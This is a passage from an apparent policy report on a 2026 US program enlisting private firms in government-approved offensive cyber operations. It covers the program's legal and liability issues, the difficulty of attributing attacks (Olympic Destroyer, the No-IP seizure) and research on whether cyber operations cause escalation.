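Cooley used "Hack Back" in the title of its alert on the program and described the idea as responding to hackers on victims' behalf. That description has some basis, because the White House lets participating companies make commercial agreements with other businesses and use those businesses' threat information to propose operations. For example, a hospital could give its logs to a participating security company, which could then ask the government for permission to act against the hospital's attacker.

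The program differs from hack-back, however, because the victim does not make the decision. The company acts for the government and under its supervision, and it may target a gang that has never attacked it or its customers. The directors can refuse a proposal for any reason, unlike the FBI under the Graves bill. A company outside the program gains no new right, and a participating company that acts without approval is in the same position as any other intruder. Mondaq's *Cyber Offensive* likewise notes that the memorandum does not purport to authorize companies to hack independently.

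The program's legality also depends on this difference. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity "of" a law enforcement or intelligence agency. The White House describes the program in nearly identical words, as part of lawful operations "carried out by Federal law enforcement". If the hacking counts as the agency's activity, the exemption may cover the company that performs it.

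That reading is plausible, but no prosecution or lawsuit has tested whether the exemption covers private parties. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, notes that the exemption does not expressly mention them, but also does not require the people doing the work to be government employees. Aaron Cooper, a former Justice Department computer crime prosecutor now at the law firm Jenner & Block, and two colleagues raised the problem in March, five months before Trump signed the memorandum. In September, Cooper and Chertoff (2026) still treated the act as the main legal obstacle in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*.

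Federal prosecutors are unlikely to charge a company for following the Justice Department's written instructions. But companies want more than a favorable interpretation of the exemption, because private plaintiffs might still sue and a later administration might read it differently.

### Lawsuits, foreign courts and payment

A president cannot grant immunity from lawsuits by memorandum. eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* reports that Trump's memorandum gives participants no express immunity and no promise that the government will cover their losses. The White House also included the standard clause that the memorandum creates no legal rights enforceable against the United States, so a company has little to rely on if officials later disown an operation.

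Under the Supreme Court's 1940 decision in *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.*, contractors can generally defend themselves by showing that the government validly authorized the work and that they did what it directed. For a participating company, the written approval would be the main evidence. A vague approval would make the defense harder to use, and a company that accessed the wrong computer could lose it entirely. Careful companies therefore have their own reason to ask officials for narrow, detailed instructions.

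American contractor law offers no protection abroad. Weinstein, Podair and Saini warn in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (October 2026) that participants may not be able to rely on immunity. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a British case in which dissidents living in the United Kingdom sued Bahrain for allegedly putting spyware on their computers. The UK Supreme Court held that Bahrain could not claim state immunity, and a private contractor is unlikely to be treated better than a state. But the dissidents brought a civil claim for personal injury, so the ruling does not settle how a foreign court would treat a criminal charge or a hosting company's claim for lost business.

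Washington could reduce this risk by getting consent from the country where a server is located, or by limiting companies' operations to countries that have agreed to the program. The public text requires neither, though State Department review could produce the same result case by case.

How companies will earn money is just as uncertain. The government could pay them by the hour or by the operation, if Congress provides the funds. Banks and insurers might instead pay companies to collect evidence and propose operations against the gangs that cost them most. The White House anticipated a conflict of interest, since companies must disclose these agreements to the National Coordination Center. Disclosure would show officials that a bank had paid for a proposal, but it would not lead companies to propose operations for victims who cannot pay. The White House did not say whether a company could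 keep a share of recovered money.

Bailey (2026) expects these gaps to affect who joins. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, he argues that executives at companies able to operate on a large scale are unlikely to accept poorly defined legal and operational risks. If he is right, the program will attract smaller firms, which have less to lose but are also the least able to pay for a serious mistake. Large companies can already go to court instead, as Microsoft and Google did, without touching a criminal's server themselves.

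Congress could settle the liability question by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or by promising to cover participants' losses. Senators included a provision on contractors in their work on the 2027 defense bill, but it is unclear whether the provision remains.

### Progress since August

The directors had 60 days, until October 11, 2026, to establish the operating procedures. No operation may go ahead unless it complies with these procedures, which must set the standards for companies, the rules on bonds and the steps for reviewing a target. In August, CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warned that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break" the program, and the procedures were the obvious place to supply them.

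There is no public sign that the directors met the deadline or have issued the procedures since. Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still working to fill the program's leadership posts and had not resolved how to pay companies or protect them. This suggests, but does not prove, that the procedures were late, because the directors were supposed to write them. The White House did not require anyone to publish the procedures, and parts may have to stay secret to match the classified annex. Companies deciding whether to apply would presumably need to see at least some of the text.

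In November the government announced a Threat Disruption Center, which is separate from the August program but involves the same National Coordination Center. *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims' cash* (Markovic 2026) describes it as a partnership between police and private firms to pause victims' payments and disrupt scam and sextortion networks. The companies act under their own terms of service, for example by closing accounts on their platforms, so they do not need an exemption from the hacking laws. The center could therefore start work while the August program waited for its rules.

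The directors' first status report is due to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director on February 8, 2027. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that Trump removed Sean Cairncross as national cyber director in November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling in while the Senate considers Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, for the post. The White House did not require the directors to send the report to Congress.

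## Can the attacker be identified before the response?

Supporters of hack-back, standing authority and case-by-case approval disagree about who should decide on a response and how much that person can know in time. Who is right depends partly on what "identifying the attacker" means.

### Machine, operator and state

In his 2016 essay *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin separates three findings: which machine is sending the attack, which person is controlling it, and who is ultimately responsible. In his example, George, at a keyboard in Greece, attacks a Department of Defense computer in San Francisco through a hijacked machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George is a Chinese citizen in a Russian crime group. The group's leader recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about the San Francisco facility.

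Finding the machine is mostly technical work. Investigators take the address from the victim's logs, look up the internet provider and ask for the subscriber's name. The provider may be unable to answer, because it keeps such records only briefly or shares one address among many customers. If it can answer, the subscriber may be someone whose computer the attacker used as a relay. If that computer is in Arkansas, a warrant would let investigators search it for clues to the next machine, such as malware that regularly contacts an address in Greece. If it is in Brazil, they would need the Brazilian authorities' help or would have to hack into it.

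A victim can see the nearest machine in the chain almost at once, but tracing the other machines takes as long as their owners and the police forces involved take to reply. Google's engineers reached the computer in Taiwan within weeks, but they did so by accessing it themselves instead of waiting for replies.

Even the immediate source address of an attack can be false. An attacker who floods a network with one-way traffic needs no reply, so they can easily put somebody else's address on each packet. A defender who automatically strikes back at the apparent source may therefore hit a target the attacker chose. Faking the address is much harder in a break-in, because the intruder has to receive replies.

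Logs cannot show who was at the keyboard, since a thief may have been using the account owner's password. Lin compares this to tracing a car that killed a pedestrian, when the owner may not have been driving. To identify the operator, investigators combine weaker clues, such as a username found in both the malware and a dating profile, or a question the suspect posted on a forum that an intelligence agency had infiltrated. Typing rhythm can be distinctive, but it only helps if investigators have an earlier sample from a known person.

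Responsibility for an attack is partly a political judgment. A government may ban hacking but fail to stop it, or it may tolerate, encourage or direct hacking, or carry it out with its own staff. Technical evidence can't settle how much involvement makes a state responsible. In George's case, officials could argue for blaming Greece, China, the crime group or Russia.

Investigators do not always reach these findings in order. In 2013 the security company Mandiant reported on a group that had been stealing from companies since 2006. It traced much of the traffic to Shanghai, found that most of the intruders' remote sessions used a Chinese keyboard setting, and noticed that the victims were in industries China considered strategic. Mandiant linked the group to a unit of the Chinese army with high confidence but could not be sure of any member's real name.

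The best public figures on timing come from EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, part of a European database of cyber incidents. Most public attributions are made within four months of the start of an incident, but some take 50 months or longer. These figures do not measure how soon a commander would know who the attacker is. They include gangs' claims of responsibility for their own attacks, which shorten the typical time, and official accusations tend to take longer. But a government may identify the attacker well before it says so publicly, and the count starts when the attack begins, which can be long before the victim notices.

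Attribution depends heavily on preparation. The US government blamed North Korea within weeks for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, reportedly with help from monitoring tools it had already placed in networks an adversary might use. Critics still found the published evidence weak and suspected a disgruntled insider. Lin concludes that "what is hard is prompt high-confidence attribution", and a defender needs prompt answers during an attack.

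### Olympic Destroyer

On February 9, 2018, malware hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. According to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, a post on the security company Kaspersky's Securelist blog, the attack shut down monitors and Wi-Fi before the opening ceremony and took the Games' website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets.

Analysts quickly found code that resembled the work of several known groups. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) reported many leads but no conclusion. It warned that this mix of similarities might be a false flag, evidence an attacker plants to make someone else look guilty.

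The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The file-erasing component worked much like a known Lazarus program, overwriting files with zeros in blocks of the same size. The two also had identical "Rich headers", hidden records that Microsoft's programming tools leave in a finished program, listing the tools used and how many parts each produced. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky's finding of a "100% match" with Lazarus components and no overlap with any other file the company knew.

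Securelist's analysts showed that the header was forged. It listed tools from Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and its startup code could only have come from the 2010 version. A nearly identical program built with the 2010 tools had a completely different header, so the attackers must have copied theirs from Lazarus. The analysts also found another copy of the file-eraser with a genuine header. If its timestamp is right, the attackers built it less than two hours after they hit hotels near the Games, and probably forgot the disguise because they were in a hurry.

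Kaspersky has given two accounts of how close it came to being fooled. Its analysts wrote on the company's blog that the match had seemed too good to be true from the beginning. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* says the researchers preliminarily concluded that Lazarus was responsible, then changed their minds after working at an affected site in South Korea. They noticed the match on February 13 and published their correction on March 8. The British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, 32 months after the attack, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia.

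If Britain was right, anyone who had retaliated against North Korea in the first weeks would have punished the wrong country and rewarded the forgers. A standing permission to respond could make that mistake easier. Later in 2018 Congress named North Korea among the four countries whose campaigns against Americans could justify continuing operations by Cyber Command. One forged file should not persuade a president that such a campaign exists, but once he has determined that it does, an imitator can make its attacks look like part of it, and officers who already have permission to respond have less reason to check.

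### The seizure of No-IP's domains

Innocent people can also suffer when the responder has largely identified the right machines. No-IP, a service run by the American company Vitalwerks, gives customers a fixed name for a computer whose internet address keeps changing. People use it to reach home security cameras, and criminals used it for their control servers. In June 2014 a federal judge in Nevada granted Microsoft's request for control of 23 No-IP domains without hearing from No-IP. Microsoft was supposed to send the malicious names to a sinkhole and let all other traffic through.

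Richard Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, wrote that the company had detected the two malware families involved more than 7.4 million times in a year. He said that among services of this kind, criminals spreading that malware used No-IP 93 percent of the time. Security Affairs reported that Microsoft had counted more than 18,400 malicious names, while No-IP's marketing manager put the number of bad sites at "2,000 or so".

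The two companies disagreed even more about the damage. No-IP said in *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) that nearly 5 million names had stopped working, and that 1.8 million customer websites and devices had become unreachable, because Microsoft's misconfigured servers could not handle billions of requests a day. The Register (2014) reported up to four million disabled customers. Microsoft acknowledged only that "a number of" customers had lost service through a "technical error". No-IP said that Microsoft had cited 22,000 abusive names, many of them already banned. Even with that higher count, No-IP's total implies that more than 200 other names stopped working for each suspect one.

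Microsoft began returning the domains on July 2, two days after the seizure. Lemos (2014), in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*, reported that the last users were back after nearly a week. One customer commented on No-IP's post that he relied on the service for the cameras he used to check on his infirm mother, who lived alone.

The EFF, a digital rights group that criticized the seizure, accepted that it took down the botnets and left the internet better off. Microsoft's list of malicious names may have been mostly accurate when compiled, but the company seized whole domains and relied on a filter that failed. Microsoft also complained that No-IP had ignored repeated reports of abuse, while No-IP said an email to its abuse team would have been enough. In the settlement, Microsoft conceded that No-IP was not knowingly involved and had acted immediately once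 it saw the evidence, which supports No-IP's side of the dispute.

### How a good detector accuses the innocent

Microsoft at least had a list of suspects it had studied. A defender who has to pick attackers out of ordinary traffic faces a harder problem, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000,000 suspect connections, 100 come from attackers. A detector catches 99 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest:

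- **Attackers flagged:** 100 × 0.99 = 99
- **Innocents flagged:** 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about 9 percent of the flagged connections come from attackers. The detector rarely flags any given innocent connection, but there are almost 10,000 innocent connections for every hostile one. A defender who struck back at every flagged connection would hit ten innocent ones for each hostile one.

Now suppose the defender runs a second check of the same quality on the flagged connections, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first:

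- **Attackers remaining:** 99 × 0.99 ≈ 98
- **Innocents remaining:** 1,000 × 0.001 = 1

About 99 percent of the remaining connections are now hostile, and the defender has missed only two attackers. Lin makes the same point with radars. If several radars each detect a target in the same place with low confidence, they are very unlikely to all be wrong, as long as they work independently.

The improvement disappears quickly if the checks can fail for the same reason. Suppose one in ten of the false alarms has a cause that fools both checks, such as an outdated list of hostile addresses that both use. The second check would then wrongly flag those 100 innocent connections, plus the one it flags by chance. Of the 199 connections flagged by both checks, 98 would be attackers and 101 would be innocent.

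An attacker who plants a false trail creates this common cause on purpose. In Olympic Destroyer, the file-erasing code and the header looked like separate clues to Lazarus, but the people who wrote the program could shape both. An analyst who treated the clues as independent would have grown more confident with each one. Kaspersky's perfect match did not rule out forgery either. The fingerprint had never matched an unrelated file, but the makers of those files had not been trying to imitate Lazarus.

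False trails may also be getting easier to create. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders, who runs RunSafe Security, says that sophisticated ones used to take considerable expertise, and that AI can help attackers copy another group's style, language and choice of servers. Tim Chang of the security firm Thales replies that the same technology helps defenders examine traffic. That will help if they find inconsistencies like the ones in the forged header, but not if they only analyze the planted evidence more quickly.

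The most useful second check relies on something the attacker cannot alter or does not know about, such as an informant or monitoring tools inside the attacker's network. Even then, the 98 correct results identify only machines, and many of those machines could belong to people like Karen.

### Doubts about criminal cases

Some practitioners raised these problems in August 2026, when the White House let companies take part in operations against criminal groups. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) quotes Nick Carr, who works on threat intelligence at Microsoft and previously spent almost four years running a global team that tracked cybercrime and ransomware. Carr said that few organizations can repeatedly identify criminals correctly, and that some government agencies cannot. "People are regularly and willingly wrong on pretty important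 incidents," he wrote.

Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, was more concerned about bystanders. In KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026), he describes a company that targets a criminal's data center and takes down a hospital's or a transportation company's servers. Even accurate attribution would not prevent this, because other organizations can share the data center with the criminal.

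The reply is that officials will check the companies' work, and Carr himself accepted that a well-designed program could reduce the risk. Chertoff explains that the procedures must include standard templates for identifying targets and a way of deciding whether each target is an eligible criminal group. Officials must also consult other agencies and approve each operation in writing. These agencies may hold intercepted messages or informants' reports that no company has, which would make their review an independent check, but if they only reread the company's logs, they will repeat its mistakes.

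Review is probably better at catching a wrong server than a hidden link to a state, especially as officials may presume a foreign group has no such link unless clear intelligence shows one. In War on the Rocks' *Beneath the Surface*, Emily Harding of CSIS describes Russian groups that the Kremlin effectively owns, government employees who moonlight as criminals, and gangs that occasionally do the state a favor. She supports involving companies, but first wants clear definitions of affiliation and strong intelligence on these relationships. She also fears that governments will adopt criminal groups to protect them. That incentive is weaker than she suggests, because occasional favors would not exempt a gang from the program.

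### Which responses need which findings

Lin argues that what a decision-maker needs to find out depends on what he wants to do. If files are vanishing from the computer in San Francisco, its administrator needs to cut off Karen's machine, and can do that without identifying George. Similarly, a defender needs to identify only the machine to block an address, ask a hosting company to suspend a server, or redirect infected machines to a sinkhole. The same is true of a government that briefly disables a control server or deletes known malware from a router. But both also have to find out who else depends on the machine, and Microsoft's engineers failed to allow for those other users.

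These are the strongest candidates for predelegated authority because the evidence can arrive quickly and most of the effects are reversible. An official could set limits in advance, such as requiring two checks that draw on different sources and allowing only a short disruption. Deleting data is harder to justify on this evidence alone, since a mistake would be permanent.

Police need the operator's identity to make an arrest, and establishing it can take years. Retaliating against a state, or trying to deter it through punishment, requires all three findings, although Mandiant's case shows that investigators may not need the operator's name. Lin adds that officials should want more confidence when the response is more severe or the accused country is more powerful, but he accepts that they sometimes have to act with less than they would like.

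Attributing an attack to a state usually takes weeks or months, so the need for speed is little reason to take the decision away from the president. The exception is when the government identified the adversary long before. On election day in 2018, Cyber Command did not have to work out who ran the Internet Research Agency, because the agency's 2016 campaign had already made it a known target. Standing authority makes the most sense against named targets like this one, and much less sense against a new attack that only resembles an old one.

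In the hospital case, the defenders would know at 3 a.m. which routers were sending the traffic and, thanks to the security company, which Dutch server controlled them. That could justify asking the hosting company to isolate the server, or an official approving disrupting it for a few hours if nobody else was using it. It would not justify wiping the server, and it would not show whether a government was behind the gang.

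## Does acting inside foreign networks provoke escalation?

If the gang behind the hospital attack turned out to work for a foreign intelligence service, whoever disabled the gang's Dutch server would have acted against a foreign government, perhaps without knowing it. That government might ignore the loss, attack more hospitals, or do something worse. Its likely reaction matters to the case for delegation, because a president can more safely delegate decisions that rarely lead to a crisis.

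### What counts as escalation

In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey, a cyber conflict scholar at Columbia University, and the political scientist Robert Jervis use a 2008 RAND study's definition of escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A state can therefore escalate unintentionally by crossing a threshold that only the other side considers significant.

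Escalation can stay within cyberspace, with states answering hacking with worse hacking, or it can lead to armed force. Two countries could do ever more damage to each other's networks for decades without coming closer to war, so evidence of one kind of escalation may be weak evidence of the other.

Martin Libicki, a longtime RAND analyst, counts incidents as escalation only if one is a response to another. Healey and Jervis drop this condition because governments often react to an accumulation of offenses and hide their retaliation. The difference in definition largely explains why the two sides read the record differently, since few known cyberattacks are provable reprisals but attacks have clearly become more serious since the 1980s.

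The RAND study also distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. An officer with delegated authority is unlikely to start a war deliberately. The greater danger is that he approves an operation that seems routine but crosses a line he did not know about, which would be inadvertent escalation. If his malware spread to computers nobody meant to touch, the escalation would be accidental.

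### Agreed competition

Supporters of persistent engagement have a theory of why constant operations should not escalate. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, start from "agreed battle", the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's term for a fight in which both sides accept limits without necessarily discussing them. They argue that rival states have reached a similar understanding in cyberspace, which they call agreed competition, where states hack each other continuously but keep the effects below those of an armed attack.

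Fischerkeller and Harknett give two main reasons why states keep their cyber operations below the level of armed attack. First, the victim of an armed attack may respond in self-defense with conventional weapons, which exposes the attacker to much greater risks. Second, a destructive cyber war would probably be long and expensive and bring few lasting gains, while states can get more by stealing designs or undermining confidence in elections. States also learn from repeated encounters what their rivals will tolerate.

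Within these limits, a state can compete by reaching more systems or by working through more third parties' networks. Fischerkeller and Harknett call this interaction, and they reserve "escalation" for cases where a state exceeds the limits, for example by causing physical damage. They compare normal competition to grappling, in which opponents are always in contact and try to gain an advantage without violence. They also point out that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, did not set off a spiral of attacks, and that the rivals returned to ordinary competition.

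Fischerkeller and Harknett accept that the arrangement could break down. A state that kept losing power relative to its rivals might see no way to recover except a destructive attack. They conclude that persistent engagement makes the system more stable because it keeps a state from falling that far behind.

Acting inside foreign networks protects the state that does it but may endanger others. If Cyber Command succeeded year after year against Iran, Iran would become a declining state with a reason to break the rules. Fischerkeller and Harknett partly allow for this when they say a state with a sustained advantage has reason to show restraint. But an officer deciding on one operation cannot judge whether the United States is winning too much overall. Someone in Washington would have to watch the whole campaign and tell Cyber Command when to ease off.

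They also warn that adversaries may first respond to the new strategy with conspicuous attacks meant to frighten Washington into dropping it, and advise policymakers to hold firm. The advice may be good, but the warning makes the theory difficult to test, because supporters could explain a rise in attacks as a bluff while critics would see it as the escalation they had predicted.

Writing in Lawfare, James Miller, formerly the Pentagon's top policy official, and Neal Pollard welcomed the idea that rivals can learn each other's limits through repeated encounters. But they disputed that states could confine an agreed competition to cyberspace, because a government that is losing in its networks can respond with sanctions, ships or militias.

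### The objection that engagement feeds itself

Healey frames the disagreement as one about feedback. Negative feedback pushes a disturbed system back toward where it started, while positive feedback makes each movement produce a larger one in the same direction. In *Rough and Ready Frameworks to Measure Persistent Engagement and Deterrence* (Healey 2019), "hawks" expect American counterattacks to push adversaries back toward calmer behavior, and "owls" fear that they will provoke more reckless attacks. Healey wrote at the time that there was no evidence either way. Healey and Caudill (2020) judged that the gains from persistent engagement would probably be smaller than its supporters expected, with a greater risk of encouraging attacks.

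The owls' main argument is that each government thinks the other started the conflict. According to American intelligence agencies, Russian President Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 American election partly because he believed the United States was behind that year's release of the Panama Papers, leaked financial records that embarrassed people close to him. The interference led to Cyber Command's 2018 operation against the Internet Research Agency.

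Healey and Jervis describe a similar pattern with Iran. Its hackers had concentrated almost entirely on dissidents until Stuxnet, after which Iran raced to build forces that could attack other countries. The United States also expanded its forces, with the Pentagon's central cyber force growing from about 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 by 2011. Cyber Command's operational teams had at least 6,200 people by 2018.

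The internet grew enormously over the same period, so attacks and defenders might both have multiplied anyway. Healey and Jervis answer that states have also become bolder with old techniques. Chinese hackers broke into both American presidential campaigns in 2008 but used what they took only as intelligence, whereas the Russians published stolen campaign emails in 2016. The comparison supports the claim that states now take more risks, but it does not show that American operations caused this. Most of this history also took place before Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement.

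Chatham House, a British think tank, found no evidence that the strategy had contributed to significant instability. It also reported that the commander of France's cyber forces was concerned about relatively aggressive American operations. This suggests that friction with allies may appear sooner than a crisis with an adversary.

### When cyber operations calm a crisis

Healey and Jervis think both sides of the escalation debate are partly right, because the effect of a cyber operation depends on relations between the states at the time. In fairly peaceful times, an operation can ease tensions by giving a leader a way to respond without killing anyone.

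Their clearest example is from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone after attacks on oil tankers that the United States also blamed on Iran. President Trump approved air strikes, then called them off at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people, but he let a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems go ahead. Julian Barnes reported in the New York Times that August that the operation had wiped a database that an Iranian paramilitary force used to plan attacks on tankers. Iran did not respond with violence against American forces.

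The case supports the pressure-release theory, because the president was seriously considering bombing and chose something milder. But he might have canceled the strikes even without the cyber operation, because his concern was the casualty estimate. The confrontation also continued. In September, drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants in an attack that Washington blamed on Iran, although no public evidence links it to the cyber operation. The president also made this decision himself, so the case is not evidence of how an officer with standing authority would have acted.

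Other governments have used hacking in the same way. After Turkey shot down a Russian military aircraft near the Syrian border in 2015, floods of traffic hit Turkish banks and government websites, but Russia did not bomb a Turkish base.

Healey and Jervis warn that three things could change this pattern:

- **A cyberattack could start a crisis.** As societies come to depend on networks for power, money and health care, a reckless or mistaken operation could do enough harm for the victim to feel it must respond with force.
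- **A crisis with other causes could remove the usual restraint.** Most of the record comes from the three decades after the Cold War, when the great powers were not close to fighting each other. If they were, a leader might use cyber weapons that he had held back as too risky.
- **The fear of going second could reverse the incentives.** A cyber weapon may stop working as soon as the enemy patches a flaw, so a state that expects war has a reason to use it at once. Miller told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to open a military conflict with a major attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous".

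They call this last reversal the escalation inversion. It makes assuming that cyber operations are safe dangerous, because a leader who thinks a cyberattack is a harmless substitute for bombing may launch one when the other side already expects war.

Spying can also provoke escalation, because the break-in looks the same whether the intruder wants information or plans an attack. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, consider a crisis in which the United States or China finds the other inside its networks. The side that finds the intruder might strike first, either because it correctly concludes that an attack is coming or because it mistakes espionage for preparation. Analysts worry most about intruders in the networks that control nuclear weapons. But Buchanan and Cunningham report that existing studies find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation.

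If Healey and Jervis are right, an operation that is safe in calm times can be dangerous in a crisis. A president could allow for this by making a standing authority lapse when a serious crisis begins with the country concerned, or by requiring fresh approval until the crisis is over. A delegation that only lists permitted targets and effects would stay in force during the crisis, when those limits would be least reliable. The same would be true of permission to act against criminals in a hostile country, since its government might not believe that the criminals were the real target.

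### What the incident record shows

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness developed the most widely used dataset, the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset. It lists publicly known cyber operations between pairs of rival states and rates the severity of each. A single entry can cover thousands of intrusions.

In the Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Jensen count 272 operations from 2000 to 2016, of which 89, or about a third, drew a cyber response within a year. Of those 89 responses, 54 were low-level, such as defacing a website. Rivals' responses were usually about as severe as the original attack or less so, and sometimes rivals chose sanctions or indictments instead. Valeriano and Jensen conclude that attacks neither lead to further attacks nor deter them.

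The researchers later extended the record to 2020. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* reports 433 incidents in the new version, of which 61 percent were espionage, 28 percent were simple disruptions and about 11 percent did more serious damage. No incident scored above six on a severity scale from one to ten, where ten means mass deaths.

Secret operations are an obvious gap in these figures. Suppose China answers an American intrusion by quietly disabling a server, and neither government mentions it. The dataset would list the intrusion as unanswered, if it listed it at all. If the public learned only about the Chinese response, it would look like an unprovoked attack. President Trump reportedly gave the CIA more freedom in 2018 to attack Iranian infrastructure and leak stolen Russian and Iranian files. Healey and Jervis point out that researchers could not recognize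 reprisals for operations they had never heard of.

Counting hidden responses would raise the one-third figure, while counting hidden operations that drew no response would lower it. The one-year limit is also a problem because rivals that hack each other constantly will often do so within a year of any given incident, whether or not they are retaliating.

Secrecy is much less of a problem for tracking escalation to armed force than for counting cyber responses. A government can hide a broken server, but it can rarely keep both an air strike and the reason for it secret for two decades. There is no publicly known case of one state bombing another in response to hacking, which is stronger evidence about escalation than any count of cyber responses, although it comes from a period without a war between great powers.

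The second difficulty is that much of the data on stronger responses reflects how the United States behaved when it reviewed its operations carefully. During most of the period from 2000 to 2016, American operations needed approval from senior officials, and PPD-20 applied in the last four years. Of the 35 responses above the low level, 25 were part of American efforts to counter repeated Russian and Chinese operations. Valeriano and Jensen favored restraint and warned that the looser rules of 2018 could change the pattern.

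The newer data include about two years under NSPM-13, and still no incident scored above six, which is mildly reassuring. Incidents at level four have more than doubled since the previous version, to 115, but the researchers also added four years and rebuilt the data from more sources, so the rise may come from better counting. Nobody outside the government can separate operations that officers approved under a delegation from those the president approved himself.

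The researchers also leave out criminal groups and other non-state attackers. A ransomware gang does not fear sanctions or an air force, and it may care only about money and its own safety. The dataset can therefore help predict how Russia would react to an operation against its intelligence service, but not how a gang would react to losing the Dutch server.

### Surveys and wargames

Experiments avoid the problem of secrecy because researchers know what each participant was told. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution surveyed the American public about attacks that had the same impact, such as the destruction of a power plant, but used different means. People were far more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider conclude that the public sees a "firebreak", a sharp line between cyber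 conflict and armed conflict.

The Washington Post reported that the two were more optimistic about Trump's strategy than Valeriano and Jensen were, as long as Cyber Command concentrated on disabling adversaries' infrastructure and did not expect to deter them from hacking.

Healey and Jervis read the same result as a warning. If Americans do not take even a destructive cyberattack very seriously, an adversary may decide the risk of launching one is acceptable. The survey alone cannot show whether adversaries would reason this way, because it measured how Americans would respond, not what foreign leaders expect them to do.

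Foreign publics may also respond differently. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* cites polls in three countries, which found that Americans preferred proportional responses, while Russians preferred either to escalate or to back down. It also warns that when a technologically superior state attacks one that cannot respond in kind, the weaker state may escalate to regain control. This applies directly to Cyber Command because the United States is in the stronger position against most of its adversaries.

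*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes a wargame in which players acting as leaders in Beijing tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically instead of launching offensive cyber operations. A survey experiment with 800 people recruited online gave a similar result, with about 52 percent choosing to de-escalate, 30 percent choosing a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent wanting an escalatory offensive response. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano conclude from such simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer leaders a way out of a crisis.

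Eighteen percent is a minority, but not a negligible one. In a cabinet meeting, others can outvote or overrule one aggressive adviser. But if a government authorizes several commanders to act alone, the most aggressive one matters more than the average.

The largest of these wargames, with 580 players, involved nuclear weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) varied whether teams could hack the enemy's nuclear command systems and whether their own were vulnerable. Teams that feared for their own systems did not rush to launch first. The greater danger came from teams overconfident in their ability to hack the enemy, which planned more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were also more inclined to delegate nuclear authority in advance or automate it. The experiment suggests that hacking can lead a rival to predelegate authority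 over its nuclear weapons, which raises the chance of an accidental launch.

All these participants knew that nobody would die. Those in the wargames played national leaders who had time to talk, and the survey respondents answered as private citizens. None of them acted as an officer with standing permission, a list of targets and a tool that may soon stop working. The results are a reasonable guide to how leaders and publics think about retaliation, which matters for the reaction to a delegated operation, but a poor guide to whether officers with delegated authority would choose their operations as cautiously as a cabinet would.

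### Case studies and the strike on Hamas

The political scientist Erica Lonergan, who previously published as Borghard, and Shawn Lonergan, an Army Reserve officer, think that the technology itself makes escalation harder. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan 2019), as summarized by Healey and Jervis, notes that a suitable cyber weapon may not be ready when a crisis breaks out, and that its effects are uncertain and often limited. Using it also reveals a flaw that the enemy can then fix.

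Lonergan and Lonergan later tested their argument against American dealings with major rivals, several international crises and imagined future conflicts. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, they also argue that secrecy has a calming effect, because a government that can pretend nothing happened faces less public pressure to retaliate. They make an exception for nuclear command systems, where an intrusion may frighten a government into acting.

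The argument about secrecy supports quiet operations more than it supports delegation. A commander can keep an operation secret whether or not the president approved it. The calming effect also disappears if somebody leaks the operation or the American government announces it to impress voters or other adversaries.

Case studies are limited because researchers must choose the cases and infer leaders' motives from what those leaders later admit. If the cyber operations in those cases did not lead to escalation, that may be because such operations are safe, or only because the leaders involved were careful.

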